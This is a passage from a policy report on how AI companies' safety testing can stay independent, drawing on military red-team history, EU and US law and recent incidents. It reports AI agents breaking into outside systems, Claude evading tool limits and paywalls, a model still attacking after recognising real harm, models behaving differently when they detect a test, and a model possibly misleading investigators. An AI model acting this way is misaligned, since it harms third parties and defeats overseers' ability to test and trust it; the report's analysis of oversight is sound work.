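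OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private version. In response, the investigators stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

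*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* acknowledges that its writers did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Under a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time.

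The commenter is right about the dependence, but the findings are hard to explain as public relations. They are good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI's safeguards or response were adequate, because the investigators had agreed not to examine either.

Wijk and colleagues had six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

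### Anthropic's reports on Claude

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the people who set up the tests had mistakenly connected it to the real internet.

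Anthropic had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, its staff discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR's involvement therefore improved Anthropic's account before METR had published anything.

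A month later, Anthropic reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It said Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

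Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders will find that judgement hard to check.

Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The ban will last until the company's monitoring can detect such behaviour, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). Like the limits on cyber teams in military exercises, the ban has a sound safety reason, but it makes the tests less realistic because testers cannot see whether a model would misuse a real website.

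### No public match for the scripting of 2002

No public case at an AI company matches Millennium Challenge, where the control group scripted the results and officials then described the concepts as validated. An AI company would do something similar if it told its red team to use only attacks that the filters were known to block, or deleted the successful attacks, and then announced that the model had passed. In the four disputed episodes, the length of testing, the standard or the consequences changed, but no result was reversed.

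This is less reassuring than it sounds. The scripting of the 2002 wargame became public because Van Riper's complaints reached a newspaper. Most AI tests take place inside the company, so a similar complaint would have to come from an employee or external evaluator willing to make it.

The published failures are evidence against a general habit of suppression, but some are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about a break-in at another company, which had its own reasons to investigate. Anthropic's disclosure of the January incident is better evidence of openness, since the company went looking for it months afterwards. Outside organisations also report failures. The AI Security Institute published its own account of Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI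 companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a counter on a wargame map, an AI model may behave differently when the situation isn't real. It can notice that a company in its task has an invented name, or that someone seems to have left a password out for it to find. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the test result is misleading, as it was when guards at a nuclear site knew about a mock attack in advance. Nobody has to tip off the model, though, because it can recognize the test from the test itself.

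Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were tests. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92.

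Anthropic tries to measure whether a model acts unprompted on recognising a test, not just whether it can recognise one when asked. It does this by examining the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

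The figure does not mean the model would have misbehaved in 43 per cent of cases if it had believed they were real. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

Tests can make a model look worse than it does in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, an agent might think the testers wanted to see whether it could finish the job, when they wanted to see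 whether it would heed the warning.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the score. This suggests that a model's guess about what the testers want matters more than its awareness of being tested, at least for this kind of task. A company could therefore improve a score by making the purpose of a test easier to guess, without making the model any safer.

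A model's belief that it is in a simulation does not always explain its bad behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a test in which researchers edited a transcript from one of the incidents to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. This was a single transcript, but it is evidence against dismissing the incidents as a model playing along with a game.

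OpenAI has begun to directly track how its models' behaviour differs between tests and real use. This is a useful check because testers do not have to build a test that the model cannot recognise. But a company can only compare the two once people are using the model, so the results come too late to inform the decision to release it.

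## Which protections for independent testers carry over to AI labs

Armed forces have used seven protections to keep testers honest when the organisation under test sets the terms: a separate reporting line, an independent referee, thresholds fixed beforehand, a record of changes, a right to publish dissent, protected careers and follow-up. Some of these work better in AI companies than in armies, because a computer can easily repeat a test and log every step. Others work less well, because a company has no outside authority comparable to Congress or a defence secretary unless the law creates one.

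### The law in Europe, California and New York

The European Union has gone furthest. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a safety chapter for the most advanced models. A company that signs and complies can presume that it is obeying the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, though the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

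Signatories to the code must bring in "independent external" evaluators, meaning people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A company can skip this step if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched and found nobody qualified. A public call lasting 20 business days counts as a search. The European think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, requiring outside testing unless a four-week search failed. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, but the code instead lists qualifications and lets the company pick its own evaluator, provided it explains the choice.

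California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The law doesn't define independence. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that trains efficiently could build a dangerous model below that threshold.

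California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. A California Assembly analysis from July 2025 shows that SB 53 then included annual third-party audits, starting in 2030. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version of March 2026 contains neither the audit requirement nor the ban. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will create an office that can consider further reporting rules.

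Brundage and colleagues propose restoring the protections that the two states left out. They want private auditors, under public oversight, to examine whole companies as well as single models. Lead auditors would own no shares in the companies they audit, no auditing firm would depend heavily on one client, and people moving between auditing firms and AI companies would have to wait first. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more outside testing.

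### A reporting line that avoids the product team

At an AI company, a separate reporting line would mean testers answer to the board or to an executive with no responsibility for products. The EU code encourages this. A company can meet the code's rules on responsibility partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development, and by having a board committee oversee the work.

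Reporting findings to someone outside the programme's management is a protection that carries over only partly to AI labs. The official who heard the American navy's findings about its missile submarines was outside the programme's management but still worked for the government. An AI company's risk executive works for a business that loses money when a release is delayed, and may own shares in it.

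Boeing's case shows what can go wrong when a company's employees are supposed to act for someone else. American regulators let some Boeing staff certify aircraft on their behalf. By the time of the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the company was certifying 96 per cent of that plane's parts. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

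Government testing institutes are fully outside the company. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which issued its first joint guidance for outside evaluators in July. UK AISI, a member, expects the guidance to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. The institutes don't depend on an AI company's profits, but their governments aren't neutral about the industry. The guidance gives "build trust and support confident adoption" as a reason for the work, and the network has dropped the word "safety" from its name. A minister who has promised economic growth from AI may not welcome a damning result, though he has less at stake than the company's head of product.

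### Who decides whether the model passed

An independent referee is easy to arrange for some AI tests. If an agent has to retrieve a hidden flag, it either has the flag or it doesn't, so a senior official can't overrule the result as the admiral did when he reduced nine hits to three. An outside body can also keep the questions secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that evaluates models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. If the company never sees the questions, nobody there can leak them to the model, the way someone leaked the test answers to the guards at Y-12.

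The protection is much weaker when the result needs interpretation. Companies usually decide for themselves whether a model's advice would help an amateur make a virus, or whether a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks is good enough, although a few have let outsiders check their judgment. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, including the company's methods and evidence.

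Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At this level, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet technically possible.

### Thresholds that stay where they are

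Setting the pass mark before a test takes almost no effort, and scientists already do it when they register a study's questions and measures in advance. The EU code requires measurable risk levels for the main dangers, including at least one level that the model has not reached. A signatory must therefore define a higher level before its model reaches the current highest one.

But the company still chooses the numbers and can change them. California requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic promptly published its narrower security standard in May 2025, but under a rule like this it could have waited until three weeks after it released Claude Opus 4. A better rule would apply changes only to models the company has not begun to test, with an exception for urgent tightening, which does not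 harm the test.

With such a rule, this protection would work better at AI companies than in the military, because a company can easily specify beforehand how many attacks in 1,000 a filter may let through. A commander can rarely say in advance how many ships a sound plan may lose.

### A record that the company cannot tidy up

Record-keeping carries over best, because an AI company's computers can automatically store every prompt, answer, score and model version.

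The code requires each report to the AI Office to include at least five randomly chosen samples from every relevant evaluation, so that officials can see whether the scoring was fair. When a company updates its report, it must add a changelog explaining what it changed and why. The AI Office gets the full text, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove.

Companies have begun to agree on what such records should contain. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, evaluators increasingly need to disclose details including the system tested, its access to tools and the software that ran the test.

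The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce risk. California lets companies black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed, give a reason and keep the original for five years. These requirements should prevent evidence from disappearing the way it did after the Midway game, but it could still stay secret for years, as it did after Millennium Challenge.

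### Publishing bad news

An outside evaluator's right to publish usually depends on a private contract with the company. But for evaluators who get access to a model after its release, the EU code bars the company from retaliating against them for publishing, and normally limits any delay in publication to 30 business days after the company learns of the findings.

Evaluators who test a model before release have less protection than those who test it afterwards. The code lets them control the publication of their findings only as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. Protection would be most useful at this stage, because the company can still postpone the release in response to their findings.

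Brundage and colleagues suggest letting the company correct factual errors and record its objections, while the auditor keeps the final say over the conclusions. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. OpenAI had more power than this over METR's published report on the Hugging Face attack.

Employees need a different protection, such as the right to attach a written objection to the company's release report. A similar formal dissent by David Orrik helped save the mock attacks on American power plants. The EU code only mentions openly challenging risk decisions as one sign of a healthy company culture. The protection for dissent therefore carries over only partly for outsiders and, so far, poorly for staff.

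### Protection for staff and outside researchers

California protects employees' careers best. Cooley reports that the state bars developers from punishing covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and requires the largest companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The original New York law had a section protecting employees, contractors and company officers, but the amended law does not include it. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a secure channel where people who work with AI providers can report violations.

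These laws give an AI tester more protection than the Defense Science Board proposed for military red teams, but they are weaker against subtle penalties. An employee can sue over a dismissal but would struggle to prove that a missed promotion was punishment for a bad test result.

Researchers with no connection to the company face other risks, because it can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the companies' rules at the time as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers had to either wait for replies from access programmes that did not answer or break the rules and risk losing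 their accounts.

Security researchers have had better protection since 2022, when the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith work under the main anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find software flaws, published a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers. *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes the promise as giving both sides clear authorisation. The promise is voluntary, however, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that American law still contains no clear safe harbour for AI research and that some techniques could break copyright or anti-hacking law.

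### When testers beat a safeguard on the first day

Follow-up testing helped the military commands that American cyber teams tested. It also suits AI companies well, because they can repair a safeguard in days and retest it immediately. But they could then report only the later result and leave out the first.

Suppose a company has built a filter to block requests for help with chemical weapons. On the first day, outside testers try 200 attacks and 24 succeed, or 12 per cent, most of them requests in rare languages. The company retrains the filter on the 24 successful attacks. A week later the testers make another 200 attempts and none succeeds. The company could describe this in two ways:

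| | Second result only | Both results and the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0 of 200 | 24 of 200, then 0 of 200 |
| Repair | Not mentioned | Filter retrained on the 24 successful attacks |
| Attacks in the second test | Not described | 180 repeated, 20 new |
| Likely ceiling on the success rate of new attacks | 1.5% | 14% |

The last row comes from a standard calculation. If all n attacks fail, the ceiling is the success rate p at which that would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With 200 attacks p is 1.5 per cent, and with 20 it is 14 per cent. The 180 repeated attacks show that the filter now stops what the company has already seen. Only the 20 new ones are evidence of how the filter handles attacks the company hasn't seen, assuming the testers made them as varied and skilful as the first set.

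A ceiling of 14 per cent is higher than the 12 per cent failure rate on the first day. If the repaired filter were still letting through 12 per cent of new attacks, it would block 20 in a row about 8 per cent of the time. The repair may well have worked, but this test can't rule out that the company fixed only the 24 examples and not the underlying weakness. Someone who read only the short version would think the question was settled and wouldn't know to ask for another 180 new attacks, which might take an afternoon.

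The company did nothing wrong by repairing the filter and testing again. The repair changed the filter, so the second result describes the version that customers will use, whereas the ships that the control group restored in 2002 were no better defended than before. The first result is still useful because it shows that the company misjudged its own filter and that other filters built the same way may have the same fault.

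The list of changes should also say whether the testers, the time allowed or the pass mark changed for the second test. If the company had removed rare languages from the test, the filter could have passed without being fixed, much as a power plant's defences look stronger when the regulator assumes a smaller bomb.

European officials would probably see both results, because the code requires a company to report every result that bears on the model's risks. The company might argue that the first result concerned a filter it no longer uses. California law bars a large developer from making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The statement "None of 200 attacks succeeded" is true, so a court would have to decide whether leaving out the rest was misleading.

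A follow-up test also fails if the company has trained the model on the testers' questions, because the test then measures the model's memory of them. The code forbids such training without the testers' permission. Before the code came into use, companies often would not promise to refrain, and Brundage and colleagues were still describing the problem in January 2026.

### Evaluators who need the company's permission

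The biggest weakness in the comparison with the military is that AI evaluators depend on the companies they test for access. The opposing force at Fort Irwin would keep its tanks and training ground if a defeated brigade complained, but an AI evaluator who annoys a company may not get its next model. This also weakens the other protections, because a right to publish is of little use to an evaluator who has nothing to test.

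Fees make testers more dependent on the companies they test. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. AI evaluators would find such a limit hard to meet, since only a few companies build the most advanced models. The EU code bans financial "dependence" but sets no figure, so it is unclear how large a fee an independent evaluator may accept.

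Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers, regulators or an industry levy pay for testing, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence about which would be best. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund, initially financed through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. A shared fund would stop one company from punishing its own evaluator by withholding a fee. But the industry would still be paying, as it did when American power plants collectively hired their mock attackers, so the fund would need trustees whom the AI companies could not remove.

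Evaluators need a legal right to test, because no payment scheme solves the problem of access. The EU code comes closest to providing that right. It requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, but the company has considerable room to decide what is adequate.

### Four weeks to test a model that keeps changing

AI companies release new models every few months, so a test that takes as long as certifying an aircraft would finish after the model was out of date. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators have usually had less. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often have only days, with a fraction of the computing power and staff available inside the company.

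Companies can fairly answer that much of this time need not delay a release. Evaluators can prepare their tests before the model is ready, and between releases they can examine the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its security and how it makes decisions. But they still need time with the finished model for the work that depends on it.

The model may also change after the test. Providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, and some have switched to a weaker version without notice when their computers were overloaded. Similarly, the power plants sent the extra guards home after a mock attack. Brundage and colleagues propose that every result should be labelled with the version and settings it applies to, and should lapse when these change significantly. The EU code similarly requires a company to update its assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines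 its case for the model's safety.

That rule depends on the company recognising that a change is significant. Small updates can add up, and nobody has agreed how much a model must change before it needs a new test. Military testers had less trouble with this, because a fleet that sails in June is recognisably the same fleet that players used in a May wargame.

### Whether in-house teams find more

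Many people in the industry think that a company's own testers should do most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a process in which internal teams assess the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, while outsiders confirm or supplement their findings "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also treats outside tests as additional evidence.

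The case for this is strong. Employees can look inside the model, read its training records and work on it for months. Outside expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models. The British institute, the best-staffed of the bodies they describe, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has 21 to 50 employees.

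Outside testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners, in setups that can involve reduced safeguards. This is a reason to require secure facilities, as the EU code does, but it is little reason to prefer in-house testing, because agents in one of OpenAI's own tests had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

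Better access doesn't remove the incentive to find little, and experts who know a system well can share its designers' blind spots. Companies have long hired outsiders to break into their computer networks for this reason. According to Brundage and colleagues, these outsiders can find critical flaws that even highly qualified internal teams have missed, though they work best as an addition to those teams. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of internal and outside testers for AI that gave both the same model, access and time.

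Such a comparison would be useful even if the in-house team won. Suppose the company's testers find 30 serious flaws and the outsiders find 20, with 15 on both lists. The outsiders found half of the flaws the insiders found. If they also found half of all the flaws, there are about 40 in total. The two teams together found 35, which leaves about five that neither found. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. A company that tests alone has only one list, so it can't make even this rough estimate.
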